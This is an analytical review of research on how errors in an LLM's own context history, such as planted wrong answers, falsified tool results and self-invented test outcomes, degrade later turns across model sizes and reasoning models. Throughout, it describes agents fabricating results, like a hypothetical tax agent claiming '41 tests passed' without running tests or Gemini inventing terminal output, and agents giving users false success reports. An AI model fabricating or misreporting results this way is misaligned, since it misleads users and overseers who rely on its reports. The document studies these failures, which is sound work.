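Developers sometimes run a model several times on the same question and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that the model is unsure. This check works badly once a wrong answer is in the record, because the answers then vary less.

Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 50 GPQA questions and calculated their entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Entropy is 2 bits when all four options are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. With a clean record, the seven models' average entropy ranged from 0.58 to 1.30 bits. After ten repeats of a wrong answer, no model's average was above 0.48, and Gemma-2-9B's had fallen from 0.86 to 0, meaning it gave the same answer all 50 times on every question.

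Correct answers had nearly the same effect. After ten of them, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.01 bits, and no model was above 0.34. A person who saw only the 50 matching answers could not tell which kind of record had produced them.

Larger models also lost variety, at least in code. When the conversation contained five copies of a correct program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of five problems. With a clean record, it wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those three problems. This result involves no error, but it shows how strongly an earlier answer can narrow what a model does next.

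Voting worked well for arithmetic in the MD5 experiment because each of the three calculations started from a fresh context. If Pai and Xian had restarted the main model three times from a record with a misplaced number, all three copies would have read the same false number, and their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right.

### Whose answers were they?

In *Pigeonholing*, the researchers inserted wrong answers and labeled them as the assistant's. On the shape problems, the model had usually made the same mistake in another session, but the inserted answer left out any reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, the wrong option was chosen at random. A model's own mistake is probably more persuasive, as Nam and colleagues expect, because it comes from a misunderstanding the model still has.

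They also let three small models answer repeatedly with their earlier replies in the conversation. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 43% with one attempt to 54% with three, and the other two models also improved. The models therefore replaced some of their wrong answers without outside correction. But being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, and with only four options, a changed answer has a fair chance of being right. Nam and colleagues' training to protect models against planted errors did not reliably improve these repeated attempts, which suggests that ignoring a wrong answer and finding the right one are partly separate skills.

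### Copying, repeating and reasoning from a false premise

The experiments so far measure two kinds of behaviour. In Serval's ledger, the model copies a number from its record and uses it as the input to its next step. In *Pigeonholing*, the model repeats an answer that it could work out again. The tax agent instead draws a new conclusion from a false premise when it reads that 41 tests passed and decides to start on refunds.

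The evidence for copying is good, but the controlled evidence comes from one small model on one very simple task. The MD5 runs add a larger model and errors the model made itself, though they have no comparison group. The evidence for repeated answers covers more models and many kinds of questions, but nearly all of the errors were planted.

Reasoning from a false premise is the least measured of the three, although it is what people usually fear from an invented result. The count of misdirected actions in research agents comes from runs without a controlled comparison. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, a false success message made agents complete fewer tasks, but the experiment did not measure what the agents concluded from the message.

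Part of the difficulty is that the agent may not state the premise again. A program can search a record for a counter that is ten too high or for a planted multiple-choice answer. But the tax agent might not mention its 41 tests between step 7 and the final report, even though every plan in between depends on them.

A conclusion can also persist after the value it came from is corrected. In the astropy run, a measure that tracked only Gemini's made-up line number would have recorded a full correction after the real search. But when Gemini gave up, it was still defending the repair it had planned to make at that line.

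## Do larger models and reasoning models recover better?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large reasoning model and one of the strongest models of 2025, did not recover in the astropy run and defended its repair to the end. Controlled comparisons suggest that larger models make fewer errors of their own, but that errors already in the record affect them about as much as they affect smaller models. Reasoning removed the effect of past errors in the running-sum experiment but not in several others.

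"Recovering better" can mean being right more often after an error or losing less accuracy because of it. A model that falls from 95% to 70% is still more accurate than one that falls from 60% to 50%, but it has lost more. Several of the findings about size look contradictory because some researchers measured accuracy after the error and others measured the loss.

### Larger models on a clean record

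Sinha and colleagues found that on the running sum, when every earlier answer in the record was correct, accuracy at turn 100 rose consistently with model size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect without reasoning. In ordinary runs, larger models also went many more turns before their first error.

The task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary in the prompt, so it isn't obvious why size should help. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model contains several internal circuits that do the same calculation, so their errors average out. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers from a medium-sized model, Gemma3 12B, at each turn and taking the majority answer. This helped only slightly, and the model remained less reliable than a larger one. The explanation could still be right, because several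 answers from one model may share mistakes that separate circuits do not.

All three large models still lost accuracy as the induced error rate rose. The paper's text states that size "does not mitigate" self-conditioning, while a figure caption states that size increases it. The difference may arise because the effect is measured as the drop in accuracy from the healed history, and a model that scores nearly 100% there has more accuracy to lose. If a small model drops from 50% to 35% and a large one from 99% to 75%, the large model shows the stronger effect, 24 points against 15, but still gets more than twice as many answers right.

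Larger models therefore help an agent mostly by avoiding errors in the first place. A larger model will probably have fewer false lines in its record by step 50, but each one may do as much harm as it would to a smaller model.

Evidence from coding conversations is more favourable to larger models. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns, as the user kept adding requirements to a program, and measured how much previously correct behaviour still worked. At the last turn, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.8% and GPT-4o 72.4%, while open models with 32 billion parameters scored between 51.7% and 57.9%. Llama-3.1-8B scored far lower still, and its score had fallen much more sharply than those of the large commercial models. Once a model had broken something, later turns rarely restored it. However, each turn also made the program more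 complicated, so the larger models may simply have been better at handling complicated programs.

### Do larger models follow their record more closely?

Sinha and colleagues propose that larger models remain vulnerable because they are better at producing the most likely continuation of their context, and after a series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer. If this is right, larger models should copy false entries more readily than smaller ones.

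Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in conversations with models, and three of the model families they used came in two sizes, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often each model's wrong answers on the GPQA Diamond science questions matched the planted one. By chance, about a third would match.

| Model | After two repeats | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
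| Gemma2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |

After two repeats, the planted answer made up a much larger share of errors in the larger Gemma2 model than in the smaller one. After five, the share was slightly higher in the smaller model, and after ten, nearly all of both models' errors were the planted answer. The larger Qwen2.5 model had a higher share than the smaller one throughout, while the larger Llama model had a lower share than its smaller counterpart throughout.

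The families split the same way on entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are. After two repeats, entropy had fallen more in the larger model than in the smaller one for Gemma2 (47% versus 28%) and Qwen2.5 (84% versus 72%), but less for Llama (14% versus 42%).

A higher share in the table doesn't necessarily mean more copying, because the share also depends on how many other mistakes a model makes. Suppose two models each copy the planted answer on 30 questions out of 100. If the smaller one makes 36 other mistakes and the larger one 13, the shares are 45% and 70%, the same as for the Gemma2 models after two repeats. The Llama models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them. All six models are much smaller than Kimi-K2 or DeepSeek-V3.

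Stronger support comes from an experiment on reasoning models in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted text at the start of a model's private thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In one condition, the model received a mathematics or science problem, but the inserted text was about an unrelated question. In one example, the problem was about polynomials and the inserted text was about photosynthesis.

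Model size made little difference when this irrelevant thinking was left at full length, but when the researchers cut it to a tenth of that length, larger models did worse than smaller ones. Among five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern.

When asked only whether the inserted text dealt with the given problem, the larger models nearly always recognised irrelevant thinking, and did so more often than the smaller models. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28 of them, the model had continued with the irrelevant question in the style of the inserted text.

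This fits the idea that larger models are more easily led by text that seems to be their own. But a false test result bears directly on the task, unlike a stray thought about photosynthesis. Yang and colleagues report that larger models are worse at recovering from thoughts about a different question. They don't report this for wrong solutions to the right question, which are closer to the tax agent's case.

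### Reasoning models on the running sum

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from the Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason first. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is told to think step by step. The method works on models without special training in reasoning. Gemma3 models prompted this way still lost accuracy as the share of errors in the record rose.

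Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why the Qwen3 models did better. First, they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result and may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the program deleted the model's thinking after each turn and kept only the short answer, so the model could not see its earlier reasoning. The researchers also read the Qwen3 models' thinking and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers.

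The comparison with Gemma3 cannot separate these explanations, because Gemma3 had not had the same training as the other models and its earlier reasoning also stayed in the record. When Sinha and colleagues tried to remove that reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently because they copied the format of their previous turns. A history with wrong answers therefore needed matching wrong reasoning, which the researchers generated with a program. This gave Gemma3 flawed lookups and additions to imitate as well as false totals. The researchers consider the setup too hard to control and restrict their main analysis to the other models.

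Running the Qwen3 models with their thinking kept in the record would help show whether their accuracy stayed stable because of their training or because their thinking was deleted. Training would be the more likely cause if accuracy remained stable in that run, and deletion would be more likely if it fell.

Models sometimes invent results while thinking, so it matters whether that thinking is kept between turns. In the astropy run, Gemini wrote fake terminal output inside a block of reasoning and took a line number from it. A program that deletes thinking after each turn would keep the model from rereading the fake output. But the line number would remain in any command or plan that used it, and the model could no longer see that it had made the number up.

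### Which total counted as correct?

There is a further difficulty with the Qwen3 result. Suppose that after 99 turns the true total is 412, the record shows 390, and the next word is worth 7. A model can respond sensibly in two ways:

| Answer | How the model gets it | Scored by the update from the last total | Scored by the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | Adds 7 to the total in the record | Correct | Wrong |
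| 419 | Adds up all 100 words again | Wrong | Correct |

The paper defines turn accuracy by the update, so 397 should count as correct and 419 as wrong. But 419 is the correct answer to the prompt's instruction to give the running sum "OF ALL TURNS". The paper doesn't make clear how the scoring program treated a model that recomputed the true total after a false one.

If the program followed the definition, the Qwen3 models kept adding correctly to false totals, making no new errors but not recovering from the old ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that their thinking did not refer to earlier answers, since a model needs the last total before it can add to it. Perhaps the models used that total without mentioning it.

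If the program instead compared each answer with the true total, the models must have added up the words again, which would be a real recovery. But a model that answers directly would then be marked wrong even when it correctly added 7 to a false total, so at least part of the fall in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues attribute to self-conditioning would come from old errors carried forward. The source code released with the paper should show which method they used.

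Reasoning models of that generation, unlike models that answer directly, could have recomputed a total of this length from the words instead of starting from the last total. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The result was more than 100 words for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

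### When the error is inside the current reasoning

Deleting old thinking does not protect a model from a mistake in the thinking it is still writing. Yang and colleagues tested such mistakes by inserting wrong solutions to the right question into a model's thinking. To get these solutions, they had a small, error-prone model attempt each problem five times and kept one of its wrong attempts. In one example, the task is to find the value of a polynomial at 8, and the correct answer is 3/56. The inserted thinking contains a calculation that gives 1/9, a statement that the calculation can be trusted, and 1/9 as the final answer. The inserted text did not include the marker that ends the thinking, so the tested model could continue thinking for any length of time.

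Accuracy fell sharply with the insertions, whereas every DeepSeek distillation had averaged above 70% without them. Even when the researchers added "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, accuracy recovered to at most about half its original level.

The models were also poor at recognising wrong solutions when asked directly, and did so less often than they solved the problems from scratch. An agent that can do a task from scratch may therefore still miss a mistake when it rereads its record.

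A model can also hesitate in its text without checking its premise. In 29 of the 30 failures with irrelevant thinking, the 70-billion-parameter model paused to reconsider at some point, but it checked details within the irrelevant line of thought and missed that it was working on the wrong problem. Similarly, an agent that had written "41 tests passed" could write "wait" several times while planning the refund feature without checking whether the tests had run.

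These results bear on the two explanations for Qwen3. EXAONE Deep learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it too was vulnerable to short pieces of irrelevant thinking. Such training evidently does not protect a model enough when the misleading text is in its current thinking. That makes the deletion of old thinking seem more important in the running-sum result, although the tasks and models were different.

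Tsui finds that reasoning models have little or no self-correction blind spot, which seems to suggest that they recover better. But the blind spot is the difference between how often a model fails when the error is in its own reply and how often it fails when the error is in the user's message. A model that failed equally often in both cases would have no blind spot, so a low score does not mean that the error did no harm.

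Yang and colleagues could not test the strongest proprietary models because the developers do not let outsiders insert text into the models' thinking. The wrong solutions they inserted came from a different model than the one being tested. A model's own mistakes might be easier or harder to correct, but the researchers chose not to study them because it is difficult to define where unaided reasoning first goes wrong.

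### Reasoning in longer conversations

In the tests with planted answers, Nam and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. It still lost much of its accuracy on the shape problems, though less than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. Reasoning may have helped, but the two models differ in many other ways. The thinking limit may also have been too low. The Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment could write up to 32,000 tokens per turn for a much simpler task.

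Gemini was sometimes easier to influence than GPT-4.1. On a set of questions from real users, Nam and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question and counted the distinct ones. With a clean record, Gemini averaged 49 distinct replies and GPT-4.1 averaged 48. When the conversation already contained five copies of one reply, Gemini averaged only 8, while GPT-4.1 still averaged 46. On one question, about a slimming pill, most of Gemini's replies repeated the earlier one word for word. The copied replies were not wrong, so the experiment did not test recovery, but it does show that a model that reasons can still be strongly influenced by its previous answer.

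In a larger comparison, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of error closer to invention. They split complete instructions for six kinds of tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how many snowballs he could make in an hour and how fast they melted.

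Models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on these early answers. As with a fabricated observation, the model supplied the missing information itself and reread it later, but here the user eventually provided the real information.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. A list of all the pieces in a single message cost them only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main problem. Neither size nor reasoning made much difference to the share of the original score that a model kept:

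| Model | Type | Share of single-message score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct answers | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct answers | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct answers | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answers | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 60.8% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 64.1% |

The table does not show the large losses on single tasks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct database queries in 92% of cases when it had the full instruction, but in only 32% when the information arrived gradually. The larger models still gave more correct answers than the small ones in most tasks, because they were more accurate to begin with. Laban and colleagues point out that a weak model's score can't fall as far.

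The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations for each instruction and compared a model's best results with its worst. The best results were on average only 16% lower than with full instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could succeed or fail on the same problem, depending on how the conversation went.

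The researchers suggest that reasoning may have made the problem worse by making replies longer. The reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than those of the other models, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with what the user said.

### Tests on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the comparison on newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026) reports that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement is modest for a generation of models in which reasoning had become much more common.

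Other work from 2026 also finds losses in strong models, though the size varies a great deal:

- In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the user changed or extended a request over several turns. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with the single-turn version. On software repair tasks, GPT-5.1 was among the agents that used up their allowance of 100 tool calls or ran out of time during long stretches of thinking.
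- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first question and the third, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. The newer model lost twice as many points but stayed ahead.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents before answering. Searching did not remove the loss in general, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

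The last result shows that the loss isn't inevitable. But none of these studies isolates the harm caused by a model's own false statements, because follow-up questions may be harder than first ones, and a changed request is more work than a fixed one.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that, in medical conversations, larger models were better at keeping to a correct answer over several turns but lost the most accuracy when the right response was to abstain by choosing none of the options. They lost more partly because they started with higher accuracy, while some small models were already close to chance. The finding is still relevant to agents, because an agent without a test result should say that it has none, which is closer to abstaining than to defending a correct answer.

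The most encouraging result from a 2026 model on errors in its own record is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly worse on the shape problems. But Nam and colleagues mention a thinking allowance only for Gemini, so we cannot credit this result to reasoning. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 still did worse when an error remained in the grid but was hidden in the record.

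### Is the truth still in the context?

In the running-sum task, unlike most agent tasks, a model can always ignore its earlier answers and work out the true total from the context. Longer thinking helps there because the model only needs to do the calculation.

After a fabricated observation, information may be missing too. Let θ be the real outcome of the test run, c everything the model has to go on, including its context and what it learned in training, and z any further thinking. The model produces z from c, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with the tests. It follows that

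P(θ | c, z) = P(θ | c)

The thinking adds no information about θ that was not already in c. It can still change a model's conclusions, often for the better, because a real model doesn't see at once everything that c implies. But it cannot give the model more information about θ than an ideal reader, who does see all of this, would get from c. In the running sum, the ideal reader knows the total with certainty, but if an agent has invented a confirmation that an email was sent, the ideal reader knows only how often such emails go out successfully.

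The tax example lies between these extremes. The agent wrote the faulty function at step 6, and the code is still in its context. A careful reasoning model could work through the function with a negative amount, find the wrong result, and conclude that 41 passes were unlikely. If the agent had instead made up the contents of a file it had never opened, its context might contain nothing to check them against, and longer thinking would then produce a more elaborate argument from the same false premise.

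Even when the truth is in the context, a model may not use it. Laban and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by adding a final message that repeated all the facts the user had revealed. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same facts with no earlier conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 66.5% and 84.4%. The earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, therefore lowered scores by roughly 14 to 18 points. Neither model reasons before answering, so the drop might be smaller for one that does. But wrong solutions misled the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested, even though the full question was in their context.

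Reasoning could still help in a different way when the truth is absent. A model that thinks about its record may notice that no command precedes "41 tests passed", or that the result is surprising, and run the tests. The new observation o then enters the calculation:

P(θ | c, o) ∝ P(θ | c) · P(o | θ, c)

The tool call's output, o, depends on the real state of the program, unlike the thinking, so it can correct a belief that the context alone could not. The reasoning is then useful because it leads to the tool call.

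Experiments could test this. If an agent has invented something that its context can neither confirm nor refute, and its tools are switched off, a larger thinking budget should not make its belief about it more accurate. With the tools on, any gain in accuracy should appear only in runs where the agent uses them to check what it invented.

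## Do agents notice a false tool result and go back to check?

Thinking about a made-up result helps most when it leads the agent to call the tool. In several 2026 experiments, a tool returned a false but plausible result, and agents often used the result without checking it. Most agents corrected themselves when they checked and saw a plain contradiction, but agents often missed contradictions they had to infer.

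### Why experimenters plant tool results

Experimenters cannot easily make an agent fabricate a result at a chosen step, and the runs in which it does so on its own probably differ from other runs in many ways. The closest controlled substitute is to put a program between the agent and its tool that changes the result the tool returns. The agent then reads a plausible false result with no error message, and the experimenters can run the same task with the true result for comparison.

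A planted result comes from outside the model and appears in the record as the tool's output, after a real call. A fabricated result has no call behind it, so an attentive model could notice that the call is missing. But the model itself found the fabricated result likely, so that result may look less suspicious to it than a value that a program has altered.

Four studies from 2026 used this method. *When Tools Silently Lie*, by Zifu Tao and Changqing Yin, tested agents that answer questions about small data tables. Gurram changed the agent's request on its way to the tool, so the agent received a true answer to the wrong question. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared false values with failures that produce an error message. *SSCBench*, by He, Dong and colleagues, recorded whether agents saw evidence against a false result before relying on that result.

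| Study | Models | Tasks | What was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Tools Silently Lie* | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.6-35B | 118 table questions, with 58 for comparing models | A figure, label or column meaning |
| Gurram | Seven, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini | 1,085 pairs of runs on weather, calendar and medical tasks | The city, patient or date in the request |
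| Kraishan | Three reasoning models and three related direct-answer models | 24 multi-step tasks, 1,920 runs | One returned value |
| He and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 120 airline and shop cases, 1,191 runs | A detail of a booking or order, or a confirmation |

### Failures without an error message

Kraishan's tasks included booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Each faulty run contained one fault. In some runs the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call because a parameter had a new name, and the agent received an error message. In others the call succeeded, but the program changed the reply, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

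A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether it had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a false value, and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked correctly. If agents would have seen a problem in 26.8% of the false-value runs anyway, the false value prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the rest.

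The three kinds of error message call for different responses but produced nearly identical rates. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to what a tool returns. The measure doesn't count agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it. The judge and a human coder agreed on 86% of the cases they both labelled.

The reasoning models treated the false result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their direct-answer counterparts did on the same tasks and faults, though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. But these results don't suggest that extra thinking makes an agent more likely to question a false result.

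Agents also did no better when told to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The two Claude Haiku 4.5 models given this instruction detected 59.6% of false values, compared with 60.6% without it.

The recovery rates overstate how often agents recover. After a false value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a separate run without faults, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without faults. But this measure covers only data the agent can change, such as files and bookings, so an agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user counts as recovered.

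Gurram also checked the answers. For example, if a user asks about the weather in London and the agent requests it correctly, the program changes the request to Manchester before it reaches the tool, and the agent receives Manchester's weather. Changing one such detail in the first call raised the share of failed tasks from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent made at least one call and none failed for other reasons, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

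In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded without the change but failed with it. Chance accounts for some of these, because in 47 other pairs the agent failed without the change and succeeded with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right detail. Some agents overlooked a visible clue. When the altered call ran without an error, 22.1% of the answers contained the substituted value, such as the name of the wrong city.

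People who read only the final answer may miss the damage too. Failures rose by 22.0 points in Gurram's check of the calls and values, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs by comparing each answer with a description of the task.

### When a fabricating model looks robust

Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of the 175 runs meant to have an altered request, so there was hardly ever a request to alter. Its failure rate was therefore almost the same with the alterations (95.4%) as without them (94.9%). In the unaltered runs, it made up a result in 51.0% of cases. In an earlier version of the study, Gurram had credited the model with rejecting 95% of the false details.

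An agent can rely on a false tool result only if it calls the tool. A model that makes up results instead of calling the tool can therefore look robust in a test that plants false ones.

How often a model fabricates also depends on the program around it. In Gurram's program, which could end a run before making the tool call, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs. When the model used its built-in format for tool calls, that rose to 93.5%. Whether the tools were real or simulated mattered less. In a separate test of four OpenAI models on 80 tasks, the models gave a confident answer without a successful call in 11.6% of runs with real tools and 13.8% with simulated ones.

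### Does a second look help?

In one of the table questions, the user asks which store had the highest revenue. The answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool's reply gives that figure for Store A. The amount is right, so an agent can't catch the error by checking whether the amount is plausible. It can still find the right store by rereading the original table, which is unchanged.

The effect varied by model. On 34 numerical questions in one agent framework, LangGraph, the results were:

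| Model | Correct with true results | Correct with a false result planted | Adopted the false answer without flagging or checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 32% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 38% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68% | 26% |

The last column counts only runs in which the agent received a false result. All three models did better on questions about labels and the meaning of columns, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted a false answer without checking. Across the larger set of 118 questions and three frameworks, GPT agents that received a false result flagged or checked it and then answered correctly in 15 to 33% of runs.

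Tao and Yin then compared ways of giving an agent a second attempt, using Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt was correct on 89% of the questions. A second attempt without access to the first was correct on all of them. When the agent received the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the second attempt was correct on 90%, and a general checklist raised this to 97%.

The advantage of a fresh start may be mostly an error by the automatic scorer that produced these figures. Two people graded 20 of the questions and found that the verifying agent was right on all 20, where the scorer had given it 80%. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a wrong answer misleads the agent that has to verify it. The truth was also easy to find on the second attempt in every version, because the program corrupted only one result and later calls returned real data.

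In another experiment, agents retried 24 questions on which a tool had first given them a false result. Some second attempts started from scratch, and others reviewed the existing record, which still contained the false result. When the tool returned the correct value the second time, the fresh attempts were right in 48 of 48 cases and the reviews in 47 of 48. When it returned the false value again, no attempt of either kind was right.

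A false line in the record did almost no harm here once the record also contained a true result. This suggests that getting a true result matters more than removing the false one from the record, though the task was simple, since the first call was fixed and the answer had to be a number in a set format. The finding also fits Serval's ledger, where the model followed a reminder of the true count even though the wrong count was still in its record.

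In a larger set of 1,572 runs, later results could also be false. Tao and Yin found 101 runs in which an agent checked and still adopted a false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. The other 23 runs each included at least one unaltered check, but an automatic search found the correct answer in only one of them. In most of the 101 runs, the agent apparently failed because its checks returned false information or too little information.

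An agent that invents a test result is better off in this respect, because the test program still works and would give the real result. But the agent may never run it, or may make up the second result too.

Kaynar and colleagues found that false reports after a tool fault came mostly from runs where the agent had retried the failing call at most once. Agents that kept retrying usually reported honestly. But when a tool returned only part of the data, agents almost never repeated the call, and even DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, reported unsupported values in 27.2% of those runs. Retrying may not be what made the reports honest, since more careful models may also retry more often.

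### Did the evidence arrive in time?

An agent that relies on a false result may have ignored evidence against it, or it may never have seen any. He and colleagues separate these cases by timing. Let T_S be the step at which the agent first uses the fact in question, in a message or a tool call, and T_E the step at which enough evidence has entered its record to contradict the false version. The evidence is

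- early if T_E < T_S,
- late if T_S < T_E < ∞,
- absent if T_E = ∞, meaning that it never appears in the run.

The evidence has to come from a source at least as reliable as the false result, and the agent's own statements don't count as evidence. In every case, the agent had a legitimate way to find this evidence before using the false fact.

One of the four faults closely resembles a made-up confirmation, and also the false success message in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment. The agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation. The program blocks the change but still returns "success". Reading the reservation again would show that nothing has changed. The following counts come from the paper's results for the blocked changes:

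| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before its first use of the confirmation | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After its first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. In 84 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen no contrary evidence when it first relied on the confirmation, so 72% is not the rate at which agents ignored such evidence. In the other 17, the agent had seen contrary evidence and relied on the confirmation anyway. At least 13 of these 17 runs came from one model, DeepSeek's Flash.

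The models differed in whether they reread the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the message every time. Luna may also be more careful in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that rereading caused the difference in reliance.

He and colleagues therefore removed a cue in the airline's system that prompted agents to read the reservation again. In 115 matched runs, agents saw the evidence in time in 54 runs with the cue and in none without it. They relied on the false confirmation in 76 runs with the cue and in all 115 without it. The cue may have affected agents in more than one way, but the result shows that a small feature of the tool can have a large effect.

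After seeing the evidence late, the agent no longer stood by the false confirmation at the end of the run in 26 of 27 cases. But it had already used the confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight was changed. He et al. distinguish preventing an error, withdrawing a claim and repairing its effects, and an agent can do one of these without the others. Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence early and relied on the false confirmation anyway, 14 still stood by it at the end.

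### Evidence that the agent has to work out

In another fault, the program changed the return date of a round trip to earlier than the outbound flight. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs, even though the outbound date was in the same reply. When the program changed the payment type on a booking, agents used the false type in 89 of 150 runs, although the payment identifier in the same reply contradicted it.

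These agents had seen the evidence, but they could notice the impossible date only by comparing two dates that they may have had no other reason to compare. An unchanged reservation, by contrast, directly contradicts the claim that the change succeeded. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents missed the impossible date or noticed it and continued.

The remaining fault falls between these two. The program changed one option of an item in a customer's order, such as its size or colour. The shop's product record lists the valid variants, but it contradicts the false option only once the agent has matched the record to the right item. When agents had this evidence early, they adopted the false option in 15 of 25 runs, compared with 32 of 33 when it came late. In 20 of those 32 runs, the agent still held to the false option at the end, so late evidence was less effective here than for the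 blocked reservation changes.

### The case of the 41 tests

The tax agent makes up its test result at step 7 and first uses it in its plan at step 8. Evidence would count as early only if real test results arrived between these two steps. Only running the tests would produce them, and the agent never runs them, so T_E is infinite. By He and colleagues' definitions, the agent has not ignored contrary evidence, because none entered its record.

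The missing call does not count as such evidence, because it shows only that the claim has no grounds, not that any test fails.

The false line also removes the reason to run the tests. Suppose a test run costs one step, and building on a faulty function costs ten steps of later repairs. If the agent gives the code a probability p of being sound, running the tests is worth the cost when

(1 − p) × 10 > 1

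An agent that puts p at 0.5 expects to lose five steps by skipping the tests, so it should run them. In the earlier calculation, an agent that mistook a line it had written itself for a real test run raised p to 0.95. It then expects to lose only half a step, so the tests don't seem worth running. Skipping them is reasonable given the agent's false belief, which makes the agent unlikely to discover that the belief is false.

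A reservation agent at least has ordinary reasons to read the booking again, such as answering the customer's next question. For the tax agent, wrong refunds would be evidence of the false result, but they would appear late, and the agent might blame them on the new refund code.

### The same false claim from a tool and from the model

The best test of whether planted tool results are a fair substitute would put the same false result in two places, as a tool's reply and in the model's own text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, did this with claims a model can check by thinking. In their mathematics tasks, the claim was a wrong calculation, such as 5 × 16 = 96. The same wording appeared either in the model's own reasoning or in an outside message, such as a calculator's reply.

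Researchers tested Qwen2.5-72B on 30 problems it had previously solved correctly, this time with a false claim planted in its context. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a calculator, a user or a stored memory. The model also reached the same wrong value in 3.3% of runs with no planted claim, so claims from those three outside sources had no measurable effect.

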